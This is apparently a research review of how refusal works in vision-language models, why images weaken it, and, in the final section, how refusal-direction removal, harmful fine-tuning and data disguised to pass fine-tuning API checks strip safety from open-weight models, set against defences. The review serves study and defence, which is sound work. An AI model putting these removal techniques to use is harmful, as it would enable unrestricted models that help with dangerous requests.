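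Adding even a blank image can make a model much more likely to refuse. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same white image to every prompt, so the image carried no information about what the user wanted. For harmless requests that sounded suspicious, refusals rose by 23 to 51 percentage points in three of four commercial models, with the largest rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 63%. The image affected ordinary requests much less. Among the open models, refusals rose by about 30 points in Qwen3-VL-8B, which Li and colleagues also studied, but did not rise in three others.

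This complicates the refusal rates more than the neuron search. Every prompt in the visual search included an image, so the search would not have shortlisted a neuron that responded equally to all images.

### Five directions or fifty

Li and colleagues also compared text and images by counting directions. They looked for the directions at one layer that best separate harmful from safe prompts, then removed varying numbers of them at once. They conclude that about 5 directions capture text safety and that visual safety needs at least 50. The next table shows their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, alongside the average effect of removing the same number of random directions. Changes are in percentage points, and the last column subtracts the random effect from the effect on images.

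| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Images | Images, random directions | Images, net of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −33 | −7 | −26 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 20 | −6 | −2 | −37 | −15 | −22 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

These numbers don't support the conclusion for this model. Removing one direction lowered refusal on images by 30 points, more than half of the maximum drop of 53. Removing random directions also produced most of the later growth. The net effect is essentially flat from 1 direction to 100. Li and colleagues point out that it grew from 22 points with 5 directions to 28 with 50, but it was already 25 with one.

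The text effect levels off near zero at about five directions. Removing between 5 and 100 directions lowered refusal by only 5 to 7 points, never more than 5 points beyond the random effect. In the same model, removing the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful questions by 72 points. The five directions evidently miss most of what text refusal depends on, so they are not evidence of how many dimensions it occupies. Removing 500 directions lowered refusal by 27 points but made the model almost twelve times worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity.

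Results from the other models support the claim somewhat more. In Qwen3-VL-2B, removing 5 directions lowered refusal of images by 7 points and removing 50 lowered it by 42. The drops were 4 and 19 points in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 13 and 22 in Qwen3-VL-32B. But Li and colleagues did not report results for random directions in these models, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing 50 random directions lowered refusal by 25 points. The best evidence that text refusal occupies few dimensions comes from GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, where removing 5 directions lowered refusal by 48 points and removing 50 lowered it by 52, but that model refused too few harmful images for Li and colleagues to make the comparison.

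Images also differ in many ways unrelated to safety, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the dimensions of visual safety from the general complexity of images. They also intervened only in the backbone, so they would have missed a more compact mechanism in the encoder or the projector. They say their results don't establish that all visual safety mechanisms are diffuse.

When Li and colleagues removed up to 100 random directions, refusal fell by at most 3 points on text but by as much as 25 on images. Refusals of images thus seem easier to disturb. This might also help explain why so few visual neurons passed the search, because a neuron's effect had to stand out from the effects of 300 others, which probably vary more when refusals are easily disturbed.

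### Overlapping neurons in ten languages

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for Qwen3-VL-8B, in which Li and colleagues had found only three visual neurons. It lists safety neurons, meaning entries inside an MLP, for two kinds of harmful prompt in ten languages, one in which the harm came mainly from the image and one in which it came mainly from the text.

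Within each language, the two lists overlapped by about 70% to 80%. The overlap between languages was lower, at around 55% to 60% among French, Spanish and German, and 30% to 40% between Chinese and the European languages. Shi and colleagues describe the overlap as moderate and conclude that the model's safety structures are partly shared.

Silencing the chosen neurons raised average attack success from 31% to 51% on the image-based prompts and from 20% to 58% on the text-based ones. Silencing random neurons from the same layers gave 26% and 21%, respectively. The chosen neurons therefore help the model stay safe on both kinds of prompt, but they make a larger difference when the harm is in the text.

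The prompts came from the benchmark described in *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026). A third of its image-based prompts use pictures alone, a third use images of harmful keywords, and a third combine the two. Two thirds therefore contain harmful words that the model can read, and Li and colleagues' comparison suggests that models treat such words much like an ordinary written request. One would expect these prompts to produce a high overlap with the text neurons even if the model has no shared response to harmful pictures.

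Shi and colleagues' search may have added to the overlap. While looking for safety neurons, they told the model in writing that the input was harmful and that it must refuse, which raises the same problem as the written instruction in Yu and colleagues' search. Shi and colleagues also ranked neurons by how active they were and how strongly they write to the residual stream, rather than testing each neuron's effect on refusal, as Li and colleagues did. Comparing the text list with a list from the picture-only prompts, without the instruction, would be a much better test of whether pictures and text share neurons.

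### Harm that depends on the combination

Some requests are harmful only because of the combination of image and text. In one example from *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for tips on swapping the components of a mechanical item, and the picture shows a firearm. In other cases neither the picture nor the question is dangerous by itself, so a mechanism that checks each separately would miss the harm.

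In a pilot test, a model gave safe responses to 98.3% of requests with the harm in the text but only 53.3% of those with the harm in the image. Xiao and colleagues then read 200 unsafe replies by Qwen3-VL-8B to prompts with harmless wording. In 37% of them, the model seemed to overlook the dangerous part of the picture. In the other 63%, it recognized that part but responded without treating it as a risk. For instance, it correctly identified a firearm and then gave advice about replacing its components.

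Xiao and colleagues also measured the model's attention in the layers that affect refusal most. When a harmful request was explicit, its harmful words received about 16% of the attention to the text. In requests that the model wrongly answered, the dangerous parts of the picture received about 3% of the attention to the image. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a picture can take up hundreds of tokens and any one object in it may cover only a few. Stronger evidence comes from pairs of prompts that had the same unsafe image and underlying intent, but used explicitly harmful wording in one and innocent wording in the other. In both models tested, the activations for the two prompts were similar in general meaning but clearly separated along a refusal axis. The explicit wording made refusal more likely even though it added little to what the user was asking for.

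Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, found directions in a vision model's activations that distinguish these harmful combinations from harmless ones almost perfectly. Removing those directions, however, either left most of the model's safe behavior in place or made its replies incoherent.

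## Whether adding a modality moves refusal or fails to trigger it

Vision models often answer harmful requests that they would refuse if the same content came as text. There are three possible explanations, and more than one may apply to the same model. The first is relocation, where training on images makes refusal depend on different parts of the backbone than it did in the original text model. The second is a triggering failure, where the old mechanism stays in place but the signal it receives from images is too weak, too late or shifted in the wrong direction. The third is erosion, where training on images weakens the mechanism, so the model refuses less even without an image.

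Each explanation makes different predictions:

| Test | Relocation | Triggering failure | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the vision model harmful text and no image | Refuses as often as the text model did | Refuses as often as the text model did | Refuses less often |
| Remove the text model's refusal components from the vision model | Little effect, even on text | Refusal of text stops | Any remaining refusal of text stops |
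| Give those components the signal they get from harmful text while the model processes an image | Little effect | Refusal returns | Refusal returns only to its reduced level for text |

Most of these comparisons require the original text model, which few studies include. The transfer results for speech and images described earlier compare modalities within one finished model. They suggest that the modalities share a refusal mechanism in that model, but that mechanism could have moved during multimodal training.

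### A blank image can be enough

Some of the best evidence for a triggering failure comes from images that contain nothing harmful. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) paired each of 1,110 malicious written questions with a harmless photograph that the model didn't need to answer the question. They also tested the questions with blank images and with no image. A judge model rated the replies, and the table shows the share it rated unsafe.

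| Model | Question alone | With a harmless photograph | With a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9% | 61.5% | 56.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7% | 31.8% | 38.5% |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.1% | 57.1% | 52.4% |

The presence of an image somehow kept the harmful text from triggering a refusal. Erosion can't explain the differences within a row, because the model's weights and the harmful words are the same in every column. The models didn't miss anything dangerous in the picture either.

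Newer models seem much less fragile in this respect. Li and colleagues also added blank images to harmful questions, and refusal rates in their ten models changed by between −7 and +10 percentage points. Harmful pictures had mixed effects. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they lowered refusal of harmful questions from 90.7% to 76.9%, and in about half of the cases that changed, the model mentioned the image before complying. In Qwen3-VL-2B, they raised refusal from 85.6% to 95.6%, the same increase as a blank image. Most of the models reliably refuse these questions as text, so the test may miss weaknesses in borderline cases.

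To test whether the image had displaced the activations, Liu and colleagues tried to undo the displacement:

h' = h + α(h_text − h_blank)

Here h is the activation for the prompt with its image, h_text for the text alone, and h_blank for the same text with a meaningless image, while α sets the strength of the correction. With the correction computed separately for each prompt, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe replies fell from 61.5% to 3.2%, while its accuracy on science questions fell only from 68.0% to 66.1%.

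That shows the model can still refuse these requests, but the correction relies heavily on a run in which the model saw only the harmful text and would usually have refused. If the prompt's own image is blank, h equals h_blank, and at full strength the formula returns h_text. Using a single correction direction for the whole set of prompts is a stricter test, because that direction can't contain the details of each request. It still lowered unsafe replies to 5.4%.

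### A shift toward "safe"

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked whether this displacement has a particular direction. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, pairing each image prompt with a text version in which a caption replaced the image. A simple classifier trained on the text versions told harmful from safe prompts with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers. On the image versions, it labeled about 95% of the safe prompts and 70% of the harmful ones as safe.

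A new classifier trained on image prompts reached only about 65% accuracy, so the signal of harm from images in these two models was evidently weak as well as displaced. A constant displacement alone could produce the earlier result, but it would leave harmful and safe prompts just as far apart, and the new classifier should then have done well because it could find the boundary in its new position.

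Zou and colleagues then corrected the activations along one direction s, of length 1, which points from the average harmful text prompt to the average safe one:

h' = h_image − [(h_image − h_caption)·s]s

Suppose the captioned prompt has a projection of −3 on s and the image prompt has one of +1. Subtracting the difference of 4 brings the image prompt back to −3. Everything at right angles to s stays the same, including most of the model's information about the picture. The next table shows attack success on a benchmark of prohibited requests.

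| Model | Text | Generated picture | Generated picture, corrected | Harmful words in an image | Harmful words in an image, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 45.4% | 38.0% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 52.7% | 48.0% | 40.5% | 72.0% | 43.3% |

The correction sets one coordinate to the value it would have for text, and refusals increase, as one would expect if image prompts fail to activate a working text mechanism. But attacks also succeeded less often than they did with text prompts, so the correction does more than cancel the effect of the image. One possible reason is that a caption can name the danger more explicitly than the original question did. Zou and colleagues also counted refusals by key phrases. Using a judge model, Yin and colleagues found that this method greatly exaggerated the benefit of a similar correction.

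MiniGPT-4 is a natural control because its developers froze the language model and trained only the projector, so image training could not erode or move the backbone's refusal mechanism. The model still shows the same shift, the same weakness to harmful words in images and a similar response to the correction. Refusal can therefore fail to trigger even when it hasn't eroded or moved. In models whose backbones were trained further, erosion or relocation may also contribute. On FigStep, another set of harmful instructions written into images, attack success was 62.4% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 12.5% for MiniGPT-4. Erosion in LLaVA might contribute to that gap, but so might differences in how well the two models read text in images.

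### Signals that arrive late

The refusal signal may also appear in too late a layer to have its usual effect. In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took the activation at the end of the prompt at each layer and converted it into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. They measured how closely these scores matched a list of refusal words such as "sorry" and "unable". For jailbreak prompts, the match was weaker and peaked in later layers, and it peaked later still when the jailbreak included a generated picture. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later.

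The refusal signal was late when the wording was indirect, for example when the question referred to "the activity shown in the image" without naming it. Direct harmful questions produced a strong signal with or without a matching picture, so images are not the main cause of this delay. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model must first combine picture and text into something like a direct question. They did not test this by changing the activations, so the delay could be a sign that the model is about to answer rather than the reason it answers.

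Insufficient attention to the dangerous part of a picture could explain why the signal is weak. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B how to make the item in an image, using the same words with pictures of ordinary objects and of weapons. The model paid little attention to the objects themselves, and its activations for the two kinds of picture were hard to tell apart. They measured this with the Fisher discriminant ratio, which in one dimension is:

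(difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a variance of 1, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. A low ratio means the groups overlap. Adding a written safety warning did not raise the ratio, but adding a short description of the picture raised it and increased attention to the object. Removing the picture and keeping the description lowered the ratio again, so the description helped the model use the picture rather than merely replacing it.

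This agrees with the finding by Xiao and colleagues that dangerous parts of a picture receive little attention. But Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, report that LLaVA pays more attention to harmful images than to safe ones. The results are compatible because Guo and colleagues measured attention to the whole image, while the other two studies measured attention to the dangerous region. A violent scene could attract attention overall while the weapon in it gets very little. None of the three studies changed the attention weights directly, so they can't show that more attention to the weapon would lead to a refusal.

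Xiao and colleagues did run a causal test at a later point in the process. They took the model's average activation on harmful text that it refused and subtracted its average activation on risky image requests that it wrongly answered. Adding this difference to the activations on the image requests made refusal words more likely. At many layers it had a similar effect on harmless image questions, as any push toward refusal would. But at certain layers just before those where steering most affects refusal, it raised the refusal score much more for the risky requests than for the harmless ones. The later stages of refusal therefore still work on these requests if the earlier stages provide the right signal.

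### Safety heads that act too early

In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose the explanation that the model checks for harm before it has understood the image. They applied Zhou and colleagues' method for ranking attention heads to LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-v2-7B, using 100 harmful image prompts that the model had refused. They excluded heads that also ranked highly on 100 harmless image questions. Most of the top remaining heads were in early layers. Disabling five heads raised the attack success rate by 59 percentage points in LLaVA and 67 points in MiniGPT-v2.

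Those numbers apply only to prompts that the model had originally refused. Attack success on these prompts starts at zero and any disruption can only raise it, so the increase has to be compared with the effect of disabling five random heads. Wang and colleagues also disabled heads by flattening their attention, which can add a misleading signal as well as remove a useful one. The experiment shows that disturbing a few early heads can prevent a refusal, but it probably overstates how much refusal normally depends on their output.

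The claim that understanding comes later rests on two-dimensional plots of MiniGPT-v2's activations. Harmful and harmless prompts were mixed in the early layers, separated in the middle layers and mixed again near the output. But the harmful prompts came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from tests such as science questions, so the clusters may partly reflect subject matter. The proposed order is still plausible, because a word like "bomb" can carry its meaning from the first layer, whereas the model may need several layers to identify a bomb from a group of image tokens.

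To fix this, Wang and colleagues project the representations from the middle layers onto the early safety layers, so that the safety heads can use more of the prompt's meaning. A simple classifier on the final layer then flags risky requests before the model starts to reply. They report that this lowers attack success by 97% on average while using only 5% of the data. But the classifier can catch harmful requests on its own, so the result doesn't show how much better the early heads have become at starting a refusal.

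The location of these heads also gives some evidence against relocation. LLaVA-1.5-7B's backbone comes from Vicuna-7b-v1.5, and MiniGPT-v2's from Llama-2-7b-chat. Zhou and colleagues had studied both of these text models and found their safety heads mainly in early layers too, so the heads seem to have stayed in the same part of the network after training on images. Comparing the lists head by head would be a far better test and would require no new training. Two lists of ten heads chosen at random from 1,024 would share about 0.1 heads on average, so even a modest overlap would be informative.

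Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, instead chose heads by how well a classifier could detect malicious prompts from each head's output. Classifiers trained on 10% of the data exceeded 80% accuracy for more than half of the heads. Zou and colleagues obtained only 65% from image prompts, so how much of the harm signal seems to be missing depends on the prompts and on where researchers look for it. With only two training examples, classifiers still did well for just a few heads, which Zheng and colleagues call "safety heads".

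They also tested whether the heads affect behavior by shrinking the output of 32 of them almost to zero. This lowered the refusal rate by 15% and hardly changed the model's general ability, while doing the same to 32 random heads made it produce irrelevant replies. Wang and colleagues' five heads had a much larger effect, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because Zheng and colleagues counted all malicious prompts and disabled heads differently. As with text, refusal may not depend most on the heads that reveal harm most clearly.

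Zheng and colleagues found that fewer of LLaVA's attention heads reveal harm when a prompt includes an image, and that the model also refuses less often, which is another sign that the signal is weak. Safety training raised LLaVA's refusal rate from 41.9% to 81.3%, and more heads then revealed harm. The paper concludes that adding vision to a language model reduces its number of safety heads, but the experiment doesn't establish this because it compared text prompts with image prompts in LLaVA and never tested the text model LLaVA came from.

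### What visual training erodes

To measure erosion, researchers have to give the text model and the vision model the same text without an image. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) did this with three pairs of models. In each pair, the vision model answered more harmful prompts than the text model. MiniGPT-v2, for example, answered 19% of a set of plainly harmful instructions, while its text model refused them all.

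The vision models also answered more harmless prompts, which suggests a more specific kind of erosion. A model might lose some of its ability to tell harmful from harmless requests, or it might keep that ability and need a stronger signal before it refuses. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of harmful prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused)

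The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that refuses 84% of harmful prompts and 16% of harmless ones therefore has a d′ of about 2. d′ falls if the model gets worse at telling the two kinds apart, but it can stay the same if the model becomes more willing to answer everything, which lowers both percentages. The table gives d′ for Zong and colleagues' results on XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that look suspicious.

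| Text model | Vision model | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts answered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9.5% → 26.5% | 74.0% → 91.2% | 1.95 → 1.98 |
| Vicuna-13B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5.5% → 10.0% | 75.2% → 85.2% | 2.28 → 2.33 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | MiniGPT-v2 | 3.0% → 16.5% | 68.4% → 88.8% | 2.36 → 2.19 |

The changes in d′ are small enough to be sampling error. Visual training seems to have raised these models' threshold for refusing without making them much worse at recognizing harm in text. This would make sense if training weakened the link between recognizing harm and refusing more than it weakened recognition itself. The calculation is rough because it assumes that each model places requests on a single scale with bell-shaped distributions, and because Zong and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases.

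Part of the erosion came from harmful examples in the training data. Zong and colleagues used an automatic classifier to find 247 of them in LLaVA's data, then retrained the models without them. The 7B model then answered 22.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts, down from 26.5% but still far above Vicuna's 9.5%. The 13B model's rate fell from 10.0% to 6.5%, which closed most of the gap with Vicuna's 5.5%. Harmless image data can therefore erode refusal too, by an amount that varies between models.

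Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, also compared three vision models with the text models they came from. They read and labeled 1,800 replies themselves rather than searching for key phrases. All three vision models gave harmful replies more often than their text models. LLaVA's share was 6 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on plain questions and 27.5 points higher when a jailbreak prompt came first. However, the vision models always received an image, sometimes a blank one. Even a blank image can stop LLaVA from refusing, so these differences reflect both the effect of the image and the forgetting of safety training that Pantazopoulos and colleagues give as the explanation.

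Guo and colleagues reject forgetting as the main cause. They plotted the final-layer activations of three text models and the vision models built from them. The text models clearly separated safe from unsafe instructions, and the vision models mostly still did when given only text. Once the prompt included an image, the two groups mixed. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after study of the models' internals, but it probably exaggerates the mixing, because the activations were averaged over only text tokens for text prompts but over both text and image tokens for image prompts. In their data, one safe image often comes with both a safe and an unsafe instruction. If the image precedes the instruction, its tokens have the same activations in both cases, so including them brings the two prompts' averages closer together.

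For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the available numbers suggest that adding an image to an openly harmful request increases unsafe replies more than visual training does. Visual training raised attack success on plainly harmful text from 3.3% to 6.5% in Zong and colleagues' test. In Liu and colleagues' test, adding a photograph raised unsafe replies from 1.9% to 61.5%. The prompts and scoring differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. Visual training erodes refusal more noticeably on borderline requests and jailbreaks, where the text model was already close to answering.

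### Why two neuron searches disagree

Studying individual neurons should also show whether images reach the original refusal mechanism or a different one, but two studies of Qwen3-VL-8B got different results. Li and colleagues found 92 text safety neurons and only 3 visual ones, while Shi and colleagues found that 70% to 80% of safety neurons overlap between prompts with harmful text and prompts with harmful images. The two studies used very different standards for what counts as a safety neuron.

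Shi and colleagues took the top-ranked 3% of neurons in every layer for harmful prompts and removed any also in the top 3% for harmless ones. Qwen3-VL-8B's backbone has 36 layers of 12,288 MLP neurons, so the top 3% is more than 13,000 neurons before the removal. Li and colleagues instead tested candidates one at a time, and their lists contain less than 0.01% of the model's neurons.

A group of neurons can have a large effect even if no single neuron has a noticeable one, as in the earlier example of sixty components that each add a little to one signal. Shi and colleagues' method could find such a group, but Li and colleagues' method would miss all of it. The response to harmful images could therefore be spread over many neurons, most of which are also used for text.

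Some of the overlap may also come from the readable words in most of Shi and colleagues' image prompts. Li and colleagues avoided this by pairing pictures with a neutral question. The style of the prompts may also account for some of the overlap, because the neurons that Shi and colleagues subtracted came from ordinary image questions, which differ from harmful requests in topic and style as well as in harm.

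Li and colleagues' results also point to partial sharing, since removing their text neurons made the models refuse fewer harmful pictures. The remaining refusals could come from many weak contributions, some shared with text, or from parts of the model that respond only to images. Testing large groups of neurons on pictures without readable words would help tell these possibilities apart.

Neither search tests whether adding vision moved refusal, because both teams examined the models only after vision was added. Even if exactly the same neurons were involved in refusing text and image requests, the original text model might have used different ones.

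### A before-and-after test

None of these studies finds the components that produce refusal in a text model and then removes the same components from the vision model built on it. To decide between the three explanations, researchers could make three versions of one text model. In the first, they would freeze the backbone and train only the projector. In the second, they would train both the projector and the backbone on images and text. In the third, they would train the backbone for just as long on only the text from the same data, to measure the erosion that any further training might cause.

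The original and all three versions would receive the same harmful requests as text. The two vision models would also receive these requests as text with a blank image and as pictures with a neutral question. Matched harmless prompts would show whether a model had become worse at recognizing harm or just more willing to answer.

The researchers would then remove the original model's refusal components from each version. If removing them still stopped the version with the frozen backbone from refusing text prompts, but no longer stopped the version trained on images, refusal would have moved. They should also search each version for refusal components from scratch, and search the original twice with different prompts. Without that repeated search they could mistake noise for relocation, because Nguyen and colleagues' rankings of components changed considerably between samples of prompts in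 some models.

To test for a triggering failure, researchers would record the original components' activations on a written request and copy them in while the vision model processed the matching picture. If refusal returned to the level the vision model shows for text, the picture had failed to trigger a working mechanism. Any gap between that level and the original model's would measure erosion, and restoring the original weights should reduce it. The test also needs a control that copies in activations from harmless requests, because Kwon found that these could restore refusal as often as activations from harmful ones.

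This design works only for adapted models, because a model trained on images from the start has no text-only predecessor. For such a model, the question is whether refusal of text and refusal of images develop together during training. Answering it would require checkpoints saved throughout training, like those Reblitz-Richardson used to trace how refusal formed in OLMo-3.

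## What localization implies for attacks that remove refusal

Researchers who delete a refusal direction to study it use the same procedure as someone who wants an unrestricted model. If refusal is compact, interpretability results that locate it also reveal a security weakness. For this reason, several groups have designed training methods that spread refusal over more of the network.

### From compact to fragile

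Anyone with a model's weights can change any part of it. If refusal depends on a small part of the model, changing that part is enough to stop the model from refusing. If little else depends on that part, the model keeps its other abilities and can competently help with harmful requests.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) removed a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the loss of both refusal and ability. Attack success rose from 13% to 85% on one set of harmful prompts, and from below 10% to 97% on two others, while the model's MMLU score fell only from 68.0 to 67.0. These figures make the attack look somewhat stronger than it is, because the researchers tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a prompt as a success if any version produced a harmful answer, but measured MMLU on a single version.

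How much removing refusal damages a model's other abilities depends on whether they use the same components. If a model used the same few neurons to refuse and to understand chemistry, removing them would spoil the chemistry answers an attacker wanted. If nothing else used the weights behind refusal, an attacker could remove them without harming other abilities, even if they made up a large share of the model. A defender can therefore add independent routes to refusal, so that an attacker has more to find, or entangle refusal with useful abilities, so that removing it harms them too.

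Having several refusal routes should protect a model better against jailbreak prompts than against people who can edit the model. Suppose refusal has k independent routes, any one of which is enough, and an attack disables each with probability p. The chance that all of them fail is p^k. If p is 0.5, going from one route to five cuts the attacker's chance of success from 50% to about 3%. If p is 0.99, all five still fail 95% of the time. A jailbreak prompt is more like the first case. An attack by someone with the weights is closer to the second, because they can disable one route, check whether the model still refuses, and look for the next.

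### Who is exposed

Removing a direction or silencing a neuron requires access to the weights, so the models at risk are open-weight ones, which developers publish for download. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's point that nobody can withdraw every copy of such a model after release. A developer who later discovers a weakness can't fix the copies people already have. Even so, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against adversarial fine-tuning before release.

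People who use a model only through a website or an API can't edit its activations. But some companies let customers fine-tune models through an API, and Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that attackers can disguise harmful training data to get past a company's checks.

A compact mechanism may also make a model more vulnerable to jailbreak prompts. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that six kinds of jailbreak all weakened activations along the refusal direction, by up to 83%. One jailbreak succeeded on 82% of prompts against a version of Gemma-2-9B with extra refusal training. When they restored the suppressed direction while the model wrote its replies, the jailbreak's success rate fell to zero. Adding a random vector of the same length instead left the rate at 80%.

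### Fine-tuning removes refusal without locating it

An attacker who fine-tunes a model on harmful examples doesn't need to know where refusal is located, because training adjusts whichever weights make compliance more likely. If fine-tuning works equally well on every model, spreading refusal across more of the model can't by itself protect open-weight models.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with nine attacks, eight of which were forms of fine-tuning. They scored replies from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the replies complied with harmful requests, and considered only altered models that had lost no more than 10% of their score on MMLU-Pro, a general exam. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct was no more resistant,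 reaching 0.93 in a smaller test.

One of the 21 models was Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with ReFAT, which simulates removing the refusal direction during training. Hossain and colleagues saw partial improvement in only two of the five defended models, and the ReFAT model wasn't one of them. TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, gave the larger improvement, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

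Kuo and colleagues compared fine-tuning with direction removal on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their defence, ART, removes a refusal direction during training and penalizes the harmful answers that result. SEAM, an earlier defence, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. The table shows attack success.

| Defence | Fine-tuning | Direction removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
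| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART made direction removal considerably less effective but made no difference to fine-tuning attacks, so protecting the refusal direction evidently doesn't protect refusal in general. ART also raised the share of harmless requests that Gemma-3-1B refused from 0% to 11%. TAR's figure for direction removal is unstable. It was 26% instead of 83% in another of the paper's experiments with the same model and benchmark.

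A compact refusal mechanism still makes an attacker's work easier, because removing a direction requires no training. Some defences do work against weaker fine-tuning. When Hossain and colleagues limited the amount of training and harmful data, one carefully tuned defence cut Qwen3-8B's post-attack harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might stop a customer from weakening refusal by accident, but it failed against the full-strength attack.

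Kuo and colleagues argue that both kinds of attack succeed because the harmful knowledge is still in the model, and refusal only keeps the model from revealing it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to leave less to uncover by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute how much protection this gives. They fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on questions about hazardous biology for the same number of steps. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions, and the unfiltered one reached 68.9%. When they first rescaled some of the filtered model's weights, which left its initial answers unchanged but sped up its learning, it reached 69.3%.

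Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. Their results on held-out questions are less decisive, because the rescaling narrowed the gap from about 15 points to 6, and it is hard to tell from three runs per model whether the remaining 6 points are real.

### Dropping heads during safety training

Huang and colleagues based a defence on their finding that refusal depends on a small set of attention heads. During safety training, they switch off each head with a probability of one half and double the output of the rest to keep the total about the same. If refusal relied on eight particular heads, all eight would be active in only 1 of 256 training steps on average, so the model has to learn to refuse with other combinations. They leave every head on for harmless prompts.

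They trained four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 256 harmful instructions, mixed with ordinary ones to preserve general ability. When they repeated their head-removal experiment, harmful answers increased much more slowly as they removed more heads. Before the training, four jailbreak attacks succeeded on 38% to 100% of prompts. Afterwards, they succeeded on no more than 2% in three of the models, but the fourth, Qwen2-7B, still gave harmful answers to 21% of prompts under one attack.

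No model lost more than 1.2 points on MMLU, and over-refusal rose by 2 points in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the others. The head-removal results support the claim that refusal became more spread out. But the main results compare the trained models with the originals, which had received no extra safety training, so the jailbreak results could partly reflect the additional training on harmful instructions.

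### Fail-Closed Alignment

Coalson and Hong want refusal to be fail-closed, meaning that a model keeps refusing when part of the mechanism fails. They argue that current models are fail-open because removing one refusal direction is usually enough to make them comply, even if they contain several.

Their training runs for up to ten rounds. In each round, they find a direction whose removal disables refusal, remove it along with all the directions from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse anyway. On harmless prompts, they remove nothing and train the model to stay close to its original behavior.

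In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions together raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison version, each round removed only the newest direction. That version also learned several directions that could each produce a refusal, but removing them all raised attack success to 97%. Having several directions did not make refusal redundant in the comparison model, so the number of directions is a poor measure of a model's robustness.

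The trained models also resisted the removal of a newly computed direction. On average across four models, the attack succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with about 75% for the originals. Llama-3-8B was again the least resistant, and removing one newly optimized direction made it give harmful answers to 17% of prompts. The ten directions found during training therefore don't cover every weakness in the finished model.

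Coalson and Hong also tested whether the training protects against the removal of "safety neurons", using Wei and colleagues' method for finding weights that matter for safety but not for ordinary tasks. In three of the four original models, they could raise attack success to at least 85% while losing less than 8% of accuracy on ordinary tasks. After the training, reaching that level meant losing about 19%. The fourth model, Llama-3-8B, was already more resistant before the training, when attack success reached 88% with a 13% loss of accuracy. Afterwards, attack success reached only 78%, with a loss of nearly 25%.

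This is the clearest evidence that a defence can make removing refusal damage a model's abilities. It may understate how much the attacker loses, because Coalson and Hong identified refusals by how replies began, so nonsense from a damaged model would count as a successful attack. A 19% loss can deter attackers but not block them, since the remaining ability could be enough for some harmful purposes.

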